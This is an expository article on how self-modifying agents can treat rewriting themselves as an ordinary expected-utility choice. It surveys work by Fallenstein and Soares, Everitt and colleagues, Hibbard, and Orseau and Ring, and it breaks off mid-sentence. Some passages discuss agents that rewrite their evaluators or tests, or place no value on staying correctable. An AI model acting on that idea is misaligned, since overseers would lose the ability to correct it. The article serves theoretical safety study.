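# Self-modification as an ordinary action: how an agent's choice to rewrite itself fits into expected-utility choice

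## Agents, policies and the boundary between an agent and its world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a Mars rover. Some agents can change themselves as well as the world around them, for instance by rewriting the program that chooses their actions. This is usually called self-modification. An agent that rewrites itself may become better at its task, but it may also break or end up with a different goal from the one its designers gave it. How such an agent should choose among possible changes to itself is a problem of rational choice, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from the ordinary theory of choice under uncertainty.

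### Choosing by expected utility

An action is anything the agent can choose to do, and an observation is what it receives from its environment at a given step. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it has to weigh the possibilities by how likely they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

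EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given that the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, or any one of them if several tie.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, for a utility of 0, and walks dry and unencumbered if it does not, for a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank them the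 same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

Now suppose the walker looks at the sky first. A dark sky, with probability 0.625, raises the chance of rain to 0.9, and a clear one lowers it to 0.1. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation, so two observations and two actions give four policies. With the first set of utilities, always taking the umbrella is still worth 5 and always leaving it is worth 4. Taking it only under a dark sky is worth 0.625 × 5 + 0.375 × 9 = 6.5, and the opposite policy, taking it only under a clear sky, is worth 2.5.

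An agent that acts many times needs a policy that looks back further than the latest observation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let the policy depend on the whole history, meaning the record of every action and observation so far. Their agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each next observation for any history and action, and a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less. A discount factor γ, some number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 even a perfect unending history is worth no more than 10. The value of taking action a after history h is then

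Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ V(hae)]

where e is the observation that comes back, E is the average over the possible observations, u is the utility of the present step, and V is the value of carrying on from the longer history hae under the same policy. Much will turn on those last four words. What an action is worth today depends on what the agent does tomorrow, and the formula takes it for granted that today's policy will still be choosing.

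Learning does not violate that assumption under this definition. A learning program may respond to the same situation differently in its thousandth game than in its first, but its history is also different by then, and one fixed policy can map the short history to one move and the long history to another. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count the standard learning algorithms as modifying their own policy.

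### The standard model

These formulas assume two separate parts, an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends observations back, and nothing else passes between them. Observations can change what the agent does next, but nothing in the environment can change how it decides.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is the best-known agent of this type. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. This calculation is incomputable, and Hutter describes AIXI in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm.

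Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after the doctrine that the mind is a substance separate from the body. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such a player Alexei. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. His counterpart, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and she can reason about herself and improve herself. These features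 depend on one another; for example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to improve.

Alexei is an adequate model for many purposes. The theory of the umbrella makes the same division, between acts, which the walker controls, and states such as rain, which are outside the walker's control. This simplification works for the umbrella because neither act affects how the walker makes decisions, but it fails when one of the available actions would affect how the agent makes decisions.

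### What lies within an agent's own reach

A physical agent runs on hardware that is itself part of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can usually find some way to damage its internals or reprogram its source code, and that it becomes more likely to find one as it becomes more intelligent. Some years earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring called it a strong and unrealistic assumption that agents exist outside their environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they warned that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that something might alter its memory or its computing device.

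Their remedy was to move the agent into the environment piece by piece. The code and memory go first, so that the environment can read and overwrite them, while a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. This agent can predict that its human operators will give it new sensors or faster code next month, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. Next, the computation moves in too, so the environment runs the agent, and how much the agent can think between one event and the next depends on the environment's physics.

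When an agent is part of its environment, it is hard to say where the agent stops. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as some pattern within the square, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so the agent has to learn to avoid them. The heart may drift away from the original square, and the line between agent and environment may blur or vanish within a few steps. Orseau and Ring argue that the only genuine choice then belongs to whoever wrote the initial program, but they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt that it is very useful or amounts to a theory of intelligence,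 because it makes so few assumptions.

A less drastic description keeps the agent recognisable and gives it an internal state, which consists of everything inside it that determines its later behaviour (its code, memory and goals). In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the agent is an automaton running within its environment. At each step it receives an input x, and its output and next internal state both depend on x and its current internal state θ. It has a finite number of internal states, which limits the range of behaviour it can produce. Each value of θ determines an output for every input, and so determines a policy. Changing θ may therefore change the policy.

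For agents built on language models, whether an action counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides such an agent into a frozen language model and a changeable part made up of prompts, tools, the code that coordinates them and any sub-agents. Editing a prompt file is self-modification if the agent is the whole system, but an action on the environment if the agent is the language model alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this choice of unit as a recurring question, because a system may have abilities that the bare model lacks, and compares it to the view of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's mind. The question is unsettled for people too. A rule of choice that applied only to self-modification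 would need an answer in order to specify which actions it covered, but a rule that applied to all actions alike would not.

Some theorists model the agent and its environment together instead of separating them. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give their agents beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), a model of the environment takes actions as input, a model of the agent takes observations, and a joint model of the two takes no outside input.

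### Ordinary ways of changing oneself

The most obvious way for an agent to modify itself is to edit its own code. Everitt and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to install a patch. They also describe a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover did not plan to change itself, but the damage will change its later behaviour, and a careful rover would have taken that risk into account before driving near rocks. An agent can also change its goals, and with them its policy, because its successor (the agent as it will be after the action) will choose according to the new goals. Ring and Orseau call an agent "mortal" if it can alter its code so badly that it no longer pursues its original utility function.

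Whether storing a memory belongs on the list depends on the definition of a policy. AIXI has a perfect record of its history and uses no resources to keep it. A real agent keeps its memory in some part of the environment, and the environment can alter it. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) starts from this problem. If a policy is a function of the whole history, writing down an observation doesn't change it. But Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), define a policy as a function of a single observation. By that definition, a walker who notes that yesterday's clear sky turned to rain, and so takes an umbrella under today's clear sky, has changed policy. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, too, an agent's next program may be its present one with the latest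 observation written somewhere in it, so remembering can be a very small rewrite.

At the other end of the scale, an agent may build a replacement. Fallenstein and Soares mention a self-improving system that moves from one machine to an architecture spread over many computers, where no single entity is the agent any more. Demski and Garrabrant describe the relation between the first agent and its successor as lopsided, though each has all the power in a different sense. The first agent decides exactly what to build, and the successor is far more intelligent. The first agent has to judge what will happen once the successor is in charge, and this problem is much the same whether the successor is called a new agent or an improved version of the old one.

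*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement already common in engineering. An agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or new model weights, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing program, accepts or rejects the proposal. The gate applies a special rule to self-modification. Does an agent choosing among such changes need a special rule, or is the rule from the umbrella example enough? An early answer was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. Orseau and Ring then modelled the agent as part of its world. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to an agent trusting a successor that reasons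 the same way it does. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares proposed treating a rewrite as one more action to rank by expected utility.

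## The argument that a rewrite is one more action

Fallenstein and Soares wanted a self-improving agent to be able to weigh a radical change of architecture on the same terms as an action that leaves its code alone. They achieved this mostly by broadening what counts as an action. In their model, a simplified version of Orseau and Ring's, the agent makes one observation o from a finite set O, then takes one action a from a finite set A. They call this a "myopic" view. Whatever the agent does later is treated as a consequence of that one action, like any other later event it affects. A function EU assigns each pair of observation and action a number between 0 and 1, where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o. This function contains essentially everything the agent believes about its environment.

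### The steps of the argument

The paper states the argument in a single sentence, but it has several steps, and they are not equally secure.

The argument starts by dividing an action into two parts, the outward activity, such as a command to move a robot's arm, and the internal state in which the action leaves the agent. Ordinary decision theory mentions only the outward part, but a physical agent's actions always have both. A robot that moves its arm and does nothing to its code still ends up in some internal state, roughly the one it had before. This division is more a way of describing actions than a claim about the world, and it is hard to reject once the agent can change its own hardware. An agent does not always control the state it ends up in, since a patch may install wrongly or a Mars rover may be damaged by hitting a rock. The agent would then average utility over the successors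 that might result, as it would over possible weather, and the rest of the argument would stay the same.

The next step is that an agent's internal state matters only through what it leads the agent to do. A better program for driving in the rain is worth having because the robot will then drive better in the rain. This is not strictly true, because a new program may also drain the battery faster, or other people may read the code and treat the robot differently. But these effects are also consequences of the rewrite, and a careful enough description of the environment can include them.

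The third step follows from the same theory that applies to the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Expected-utility theory ranks actions by all their consequences, whether immediate or delayed. The successor's behaviour is a consequence of the action that produced it, so an agent that has calculated expected utility correctly has already taken that behaviour into account.

The agent therefore needs no further rule for deciding when to rewrite itself, and staying the same is also a choice of internal state, with its own expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as the special case in which an agent rewrites itself into an identical agent. Later formal versions keep this feature. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), an action consists of an outward act and the policy for the next step, and the agent stays unmodified when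 it chooses the policy it already uses.

AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. The drawback of treating future versions as part of the environment is that an agent can no longer assume this. It has to convince itself that any successor will behave well, even one it leaves unchanged.

### The equation and a worked case

Suppose that action a will leave the agent in a state in which it follows policy π′ after its next observation. Fallenstein and Soares then write the expected utility of a as

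EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o′. P′(o′) is the probability that the agent observes o′ next. π′(o′) is what the successor will do on observing it, and EU′(o′, π′(o′)) is the expected utility of its doing that. To get the value of the action, one multiplies each observation's probability by the value of the successor's response, and adds up the results.

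The first term covers a case that the standard model leaves out. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, after which one can no longer describe what happens as an observation followed by an action. P′(∗) is the probability of this breakdown, and EU′∗ is its value. EU′∗ would be low if the agent's computer were crushed, for example, but the self-improving system that spreads itself over many computers might also fall under ∗, and it might do very well.

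The primed quantities depend on the action, so a different action may bring a different policy, different odds of each observation and a different chance of breakdown. The draining battery from the second step enters the formula this way, because a robot with less charge will get less out of the same response. The values on the right-hand side are on the same scale as EU, so the agent uses its current goal to judge its successor's behaviour, even if the successor has a different goal.

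A delivery robot charging overnight can either keep its present driving program or install a new one written for wet roads. The two actions look nearly the same from the outside. Installing the program adds some extra risk that the robot will not start in the morning, an outcome with utility 0. If it starts, it will observe either rain or a dry road.

| Next step | Unchanged successor | Rewritten successor |
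|---|---|---|
| Breakdown (∗) | 0.10 × 0 = 0 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 |
| Rain | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| Dry | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.540 | 0.57 × 0.9 = 0.513 |
| Expected utility | 0.690 | 0.737 |

The robot should install the new program. If the new program drove no better than the old one, the extra risk would reduce the total to 0.653, a loss of 0.037. Better driving in the rain adds 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084, for a net gain of 0.047. Installing the program doesn't affect the weather. Rain is slightly less probable in the last column only because the robot is less likely to be running and observe it; about a third of the mornings on which it starts are wet in either case.

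With the other figures kept in proportion, the rewrite is worth making as long as the chance of breakdown is below about 0.20. At 0.30 it would be worth only about 0.61, and the robot should leave its code alone. The robot should also leave its code alone if the rewrite improved the figure for rain only from 0.5 to 0.6, because the total would then be 0.681. The calculation is the same whether the difference between the two columns comes from a change of program or a change of tyres.

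### The rules this replaces

A ban on self-modification removes some of the actions from A. The agent would already reject a rewrite with lower expected utility than leaving the code alone, so the ban makes a difference only when the rewrite looks better. In the robot's case, the ban lowers expected utility by 0.047. A ban also has to specify what it forbids. In the forum discussion *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, one participant describes self-modification as a special case of running arbitrary code, in which the system runs a program that looks like itself with some changes. It could do so by renting a server or exploiting a security flaw, and a rule against editing its own files would prevent neither.

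A milder rule would subtract a penalty from utility each time the agent rewrites itself. With a penalty of 0.06, the new driving program's expected utility falls to 0.677 and the robot keeps the old one. If the penalty is meant to reflect the risk of rewriting, it counts that risk twice, because the table already includes the higher chance of breakdown. A penalty would be right if, for example, the robot's owner had to pay an inspector after every software change, but that fee is a real cost and belongs in the utility function with the cost of tyres and electricity.

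A still milder rule allows a rewrite only if it is strictly better than no rewrite. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) includes this rule in a model where the agent's policy returns both its next action and the policy it will use afterwards. The stated reason is that self-modification without improvement isn't worth the effort. This is sensible, but if rewriting takes effort, expected utility already accounts for it. The rule can therefore change the agent's choice only when there is an exact tie, and then it does no harm by the agent's own estimate.

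Comparing a rewrite with staying as it is can be harder for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. A Gödel machine has to prove that the rewrite is better. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule out that staying as it is would turn out extremely well, because its own logic might contain a contradiction. It could then "prove" anything, and so might happen to approve the best possible policy. Their own agents need to prove only that an action is at least as good as the default.

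The demand for strict improvement also treats the unchanged agent as a safe baseline, so only changes to it need to be justified. In the table, the unchanged robot has a one in ten chance of failing to start. If a fault in its present program raised this to one in two, keeping the program would be reckless, yet a rule that required justification only for the rewrite would favour keeping it.

All of these verdicts depend on the agent's own estimates. Designers who expect an agent to misjudge its chance of breakdown, or to overrate its own patches, may have good reason to restore some of the rules.

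### Building another agent

A year earlier, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had reached a similar position from the opposite direction, by treating self-modification as one case of building agents. For example, if you want to build a road to a city, you might give yourself stronger arms to lift the paving stones. They suggest seeing this as building a new creature with similar goals and stronger arms, then replacing yourself with it. They therefore studied agents that build successors. They focused on successors that closely resemble their builders, since a self-improving system would presumably leave most of itself unchanged most of the time.

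A reader of their draft doubted that an agent changing itself through a long series of similar successors was the right case to study. The reader compared this to lengthening your arms by grafting on slivers of tissue, when you could grow a new pair in a laboratory and swap them in one operation. The reply in the same discussion was that some changes might well be large, but there could be many gains from small ones too, and it would be nicer not to need a special case for those. Fallenstein and Soares avoid special cases for the same reason, although their π′ can be any policy, whether or not it is close to the old one.

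*seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, frames the problem in the same way. Tiling means that an agent's properties persist because the agent never prefers to change them. The research question is when one agent, the predecessor, will deliberately modify another, the successor. These are usually the same agent at different times, so the modification is usually self-modification.

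Scott Garrabrant gives the most general reason for treating self-modification and building a successor as the same problem. He and Abram Demski write in *Embedded Agency* that the future self is "not privileged" from an embedded agent's point of view, and is just another part of the environment. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and making sure that your own goals stay the same over time. Someone who thinks these are separate problems is still picturing an agent outside its world, whose identity persists automatically. Garrabrant grants that the two feel very different to humans, but he thinks this is because people can change themselves over time much more easily than they can make and change a clone, which he doesn't consider a fundamental fact. Human institutions do face the problem of building a successor, as when a king has to arrange for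 an heir or founders have to set up an organisation to keep to its purpose after they have gone.

The equation fits this view well, because it does not require π′ to run on the machine that chose a. If the robot builds a better robot and scraps itself, π′ is the new robot's policy. If it builds a helper and carries on working, π′ is its own policy, and the helper's behaviour goes into P′ and EU′ with the rest of the environment. The choice of which machine to call the agent affects which terms describe each machine, but it should not affect the expected utility of building the helper, provided that the agent predicts both machines correctly.

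### Whether the term still marks anything

If every action selects an internal state, then every action might seem to be a self-modification, and the word would not pick out any particular kind of action. Two commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over a version of this under an unrelated post, *death note anonymity and information theory*. The first held that self-modification is a special case of engineering. An AI that could ruin itself with a bad edit could also build and release a bad AI entirely unlike itself, so a safety argument that mentions self-modification ought to be about engineering in general. The second replied that researchers use the word broadly, to include building another AI of roughly equal or greater power but not building a toaster. The first commenter asked what important difference separated self-modification from making a toaster, found the answers unsatisfactory,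 and proposed that everyone stop using the word.

The best argument on the other side was that some statements are true of self-modification but false of actions in general. The defender gave the example of an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, and that expects to face only simple problems, each a list of options with fixed probabilities for the outcomes. The defender claimed that this agent will always choose not to self-modify, but will certainly not always choose to do nothing. The defender concluded that the term "self-modification" must distinguish some actions from others.

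The sceptic offered a counterexample. An agent, Tim, is in North America, but everything important is happening in China and needs a quick response. Tim can press a button that destroys him and starts up a successor in China, whose utility function only approximates his. If the approximation is good enough, he should press it, and most people would say he had then modified himself. The defender replied that either the successor's behaviour is simply a consequence Tim has predicted, in which case pressing the button is an ordinary act, or the successor is an independent agent, in which case Tim's problem was not one of the simple ones. This reply saves the claim, but only by making it true more or less by definition.

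Whoever won the argument, Tim can always use the first of the defender's two descriptions to decide whether to press the button. He needs the probability of each thing the successor might observe, what it would do in response, and what that response is worth by his own utility function. The commenters eventually agreed that the term has a clear meaning in some mathematical models but no sharp one for an AI acting in the real world. The sceptic would have discarded the models, but the defender thought that most useful words are no better defined, and that someone who builds an AI to make paperclips has good reason to study how it might turn itself into a maker of staples.

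One can accept Fallenstein and Soares's argument and still use the term "self-modification". Every action selects an internal state, but only some actions select one with a different policy or utility function, and the term can be reserved for those. Making a toaster is then not self-modification unless it changes how the agent responds to things afterwards.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. It divides these into the range of hypotheses the agent can represent, the algorithm that updates them, the layer that decides which edits to accept, the internal state or memory, and the interface that supplies reward or utility. The danger it describes is that an edit may improve the agent's performance now but also make it less able to learn,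 and that after enough such edits a limited amount of correction may no longer carry over to new situations.

An agent that foresaw this loss could include it in the expected utility of the edit, so the loss gives no reason for a separate rule of choice. But if the agent's goal is wrong, its designers will want it to stay correctable, and the agent may place no value on that even if it foresees the loss. The term "self-modification" is then useful to the designers as a label for the actions they most need to watch, even if the agent has no use for it.

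Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that in any modification, the part of the system doing the modifying has to stay fixed while it does so. Human beings can change their opinions, but they have no control over most of what their bodies do. Existing designs also keep something fixed; the Gödel machine, for instance, keeps its standard for what counts as a proof of benefit. In Perrier's view, proposals for superintelligence are new in that the system could also modify its evaluators, its validators, its model of itself and the tests by which one would recognise it as the same system.

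He puts this in algebraic form, with one operator for updating the system, one for telling its states apart and one for representing itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. If updating does not commute with telling states apart, then a self-representation built from those distinctions will in general not commute with updating either, unless the terms happen to cancel. So if a system rewrites how it tells states apart, its picture of itself will generally not survive the change.

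This gives "self-modification" a definite and rather demanding meaning, and it creates a problem for anyone who needs to claim that the system is still the same one afterwards. The 2014 argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the evaluator that ranks the options has not yet changed at the moment of choice. The robot could install its driving program without having a view on whether it would still be the same system. A long chain of rewrites is a harder case, because each new evaluator judges the next change by its own standards. The first agent would have to predict where the chain leads, and Perrier's result suggests that the agent's present concepts may not be the right ones for describing the system at the end.

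Self-modification also differs from learning in a practical way, which came up in the discussion of code-rewriting. An AI more or less has to learn, whereas its designers could probably switch off the deeper kinds of self-modification, at least until the system was very advanced. That seems a sufficient reason for engineers to have a word for self-modification, even if, as one person replied in that discussion, making it safe is not wildly different from making learning safe, since learning also changes the agent and can disturb its goals.

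### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the agent's problem is no easier, because finding EU(o, a) for each rewrite may be just as hard as knowing when to rewrite itself.

Fallenstein and Soares assume only that the agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory and can try to prove things about the function. They do not suppose that anyone evaluates EU for a particular observation and action. Defining a quantity doesn't require being able to compute it. For example, one can define the best opening move in chess in a few lines, as the move that leads to the best result when both sides play perfectly, without knowing which move it is.

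An agent that is part of its world can be unable to calculate expected utility even for a very simple choice. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. If the agent knows enough about itself, it may be certain that it will take the ten. The usual way to calculate the expected utility of taking the five is to consider only the cases in which the agent takes it, and to divide by their total probability. Here that probability is zero, so the expected utility is undefined.

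An agent that searches for proofs about the results of its actions, and acts on what it finds, can do worse than this. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five and get five dollars, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true. Löb's theorem, in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof of S exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five. If the choices were instead "keep the old program" and "install the better one", such an agent could turn down an excellent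 rewrite because of a valid proof.

These problems are serious, but they affect any choice by an agent that can reason about its own behaviour, including the choice about banknotes that began the second example. A special rule for rewriting would therefore not remove them. Most such rules would not save the agent any work either. To apply a penalty or a demand for strict improvement, it has to estimate the expected utility of both the rewrite and the alternative, and then apply the rule to the two estimates. Only an outright ban lets it skip the estimate for the rewrite, and even then it has to predict what its unchanged successor will do if it is to plan more than one step ahead. The standard model appears to avoid this work because it assumes what the successor will do.

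The critic is right that the difficulty has moved, but the move is useful because the equation splits one vague worry about self-modification into separate questions about what the agent will observe next, how likely a breakdown is, what the successor will do, and how much that is worth. Engineers already know something about estimating the first two. The robot example assumed a value of 0.8 for the successor's performance in the rain. A robot that had to work out that value itself would need to know how the new program handles a wet road. If the program drives better than anything the robot can simulate, the robot will need some reason to trust it that doesn't depend on predicting its every action.

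## Ways of writing the next internal state into the action

In Fallenstein and Soares's equation, an action leads to some successor with policy π′, and they do not need to say how the action determines that policy. But a robot that has to compare programs must be able to specify which one it is choosing. Several theorists have made this possible by writing the successor into the action, some of them well before 2014. Their models differ in what the agent outputs, who else can change the agent, and how many rewrites are available, and this last difference causes difficulty.

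### Edits among the ordinary instructions

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Nicol Schraudolph built a working learner of this kind, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Policies* (1997). Its policy is a table in which each row gives, for one position in a program, the probability that the agent will run each instruction from a fixed set. Most instructions do ordinary things, such as moving the agent, but a few alter the table, for example by making a certain instruction more probable in a certain row. The agent draws both kinds from the table in the same way, so an edit can also change how likely the agent is to edit itself in future.

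This learner judges an edit by the reward that follows it, without predicting the edit's effects. From time to time, a fixed procedure called the success-story algorithm checks each surviving edit. If reward has not come in faster since that edit than since the one before it, the algorithm restores the old probabilities. The agent therefore has to run with a bad edit for a while before discovering that it was bad. This is sensible for small, reversible edits, but an agent can't use it for a rewrite that would leave it unable to recover.

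### An action and a program

Orseau and Ring brought self-modification into the theory of ideal agents with *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). They modelled their agent closely on AIXI, but let it change its own code. At each step, the agent outputs an action and the program that will choose its next action. The environment can read this code but not write to it, so it can respond to how the agent is built as well as to what it does.

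In their companion paper on delusion and survival, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that an outside computer will run, which may be different. The agent's original program contains a complete decision rule. For each available action, it goes through the observations and programs that might come back, computes what each returned program would do next, and adds up the value of the results.

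Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* has a tidier version. A policy π maps a history h to a pair ⟨a′, π′⟩, the present action and the next policy, and its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far, γ is the discount factor and ha′ is the history with the new action added. To find the last term, the agent averages over the observations that might follow. The value passes from π to π′ at each step, so a policy gets credit for the successor it picks. The agent chooses the pair with the highest value.

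In this model the agent can rewrite its policy, and with it the goal that the policy serves, but it cannot evaluate a change to its beliefs about the world in the same way. Hibbard explains that the agent can only look ahead using its current beliefs, and a more accurate set would not appear more accurate by those beliefs. The agent has to improve its beliefs by looking back at its history, which it already does when it learns. He also leaves the agent's hardware out of the model, although he notes that an agent might want more computing power or better sensors.

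### Why some policies have no name

Hibbard's definition is circular because each policy returns a policy. Circular definitions are often harmless, but this one leads to a cardinality problem if the agent can choose any policy as its next one.

Suppose a robot can either drive or wait, and observes either rain or dry weather. If it cannot modify itself, a policy assigns one of two actions to each of two observations, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies. If every action also specifies which of those four policies comes next, there are 2 × 4 = 8 actions. A policy then assigns one of eight actions to each observation, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 policies, but the actions can specify only four of them. Enlarging the set of actions to cover all 64 gives 2 × 64 = 128 actions and 128 × 128 = 16,384 policies. In general, N policies give 2N actions, and 2N actions give 4N² policies, which is always more than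 N.

This arithmetic rules out any finite set of policies, but an infinite set can be the same size as a set built out of it. Everitt and colleagues need a stronger argument because their agents can have infinitely many histories. In their model, the history records every action, including the agent's past choices of policy. If the agent could choose any policy, there would be at least as many histories as policies, since each policy could appear in a history as the latest choice. But a policy can give any of several actions after each history, and Georg Cantor proved that there are always more ways to assign one of two values to each member of a set than there are members. There must therefore be more policies than histories, which is a contradiction, so the agent cannot be able to choose every policy.

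Cantor's method also produces a specific policy that the agent cannot choose. Suppose that every policy it can choose has a name. If the history shows that the agent has just chosen the policy named p, then under the contrary policy it drives where it would wait under p, and waits where it would drive under p. The contrary policy therefore differs from each named policy after at least one history, so it is not one of them.

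Everitt and colleagues put names for policies, rather than the policies themselves, into the actions, and accept that some policies will lack names. An action in their model is a pair (ǎ, p), where ǎ is a world action, such as driving, and p is a name. A function ι assigns a policy to each name. The natural choice for the names is computer programs, with ι as the interpreter that runs them. The agent uses the policy ι(p) from the next step on. It has to choose p before it receives the next observation, so the robot must pick a program before it sees the weather, although that program can treat rain and dry roads differently. If there is only one name, the model becomes the standard one.

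The drawback is that the agent can choose only policies that have names. If the names are programs, that excludes most policies, because there are far more functions on infinitely many histories than there are finite programs. This doesn't matter in practice, since no computer could run the excluded policies, but in theory the best policy might be one of them. Having infinitely many names raises another problem, because an infinite set of options may have no best member. If the first program were worth 1/2, the next 2/3, the next 3/4 and so on, the agent could always do better by picking a later one. Everitt and colleagues prove that in their model an optimal policy always exists, and that one can assume it has a name.

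The counting argument does not apply to Hibbard's model, for a different reason. His histories record only outward actions and observations, so adding policies does not add histories, and a large enough infinite set of policies can contain all the successors its members might return. But a policy that keeps itself would have to output itself. This is impossible in standard set theory, because a function is a set of input-output pairs and no set can contain itself, even indirectly. Programs remove this difficulty too, since a program can print its own text. Hibbard allows any set of policies, including a set of programs, as long as it includes the optimal policy. With AIXI's beliefs, no set of ordinary programs meets this condition, because the optimal policy is incomputable.

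A finite set of actions also avoids the problem if the actions lead to policies rather than contain them, as in Fallenstein and Soares. With ten actions and three observations, there are 1,000 policies, but if each action leads to one successor, the agent can reach at most ten of them in a single step.

### Choosing a goal for the successor

In a second model from Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its successor follows a policy that is optimal for that function. This model avoids the size problem because its utility functions score only the outward part of a history, so they don't need to take other utility functions as inputs.

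In this model, changing goals is at least as powerful as changing policies, provided the policies make no further modifications. The agent can reach only policies that are optimal for some goal, but any ordinary policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The delivery robot could install its wet-road program by adopting the goal of doing whatever that program would do.

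Both models exaggerate what an agent can do, because they let it make any rewrite at any step and the rewrite always works. Everitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that if an agent with every opportunity to modify itself makes only harmless changes, an agent with fewer opportunities should be no worse. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications and what they do, and they say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. For example, a Mars rover that has never hit a rock may not know that hitting one would change its policy.

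Naming policies by programs also leaves out how long a program takes to run. Two programs that always give the same answers name the same policy, even if one takes a second and the other an hour. A real robot would have good reason to install the faster one, but switching programs has no value in this model.

### When the environment supplies the next policy

Running time matters in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that has limited resources. Its policy receives only the latest observation and assigns a probability to each pair of an action and a next policy. The policy must finish within a fixed number of computing steps, and its code and working memory together must fit within a fixed number of bits. If it exceeds either limit, default values replace its output, so the agent can benefit from a faster program.

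The limit on memory also solves the size problem. There are only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer, counting the empty one, so a ten-bit limit leaves at most that many programs, each of which can return only a program from the same list. The agent cannot choose a successor that is too long to fit, however good it would be.

Orseau and Ring then treat the agent's output as only a candidate for its next policy and let the environment supply the actual one, as in the paper on delusion and survival. With this change, the model no longer needs separate observations. If the environment can write anything into the agent, it can write "it is raining" into the agent's memory, and that does the work of an observation. Separate actions become unnecessary too, since the environment can read whatever the agent writes in the memory they share. In the last step, Orseau and Ring remove the outside computer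 and let the environment run the agent. The value of a sequence of policies becomes

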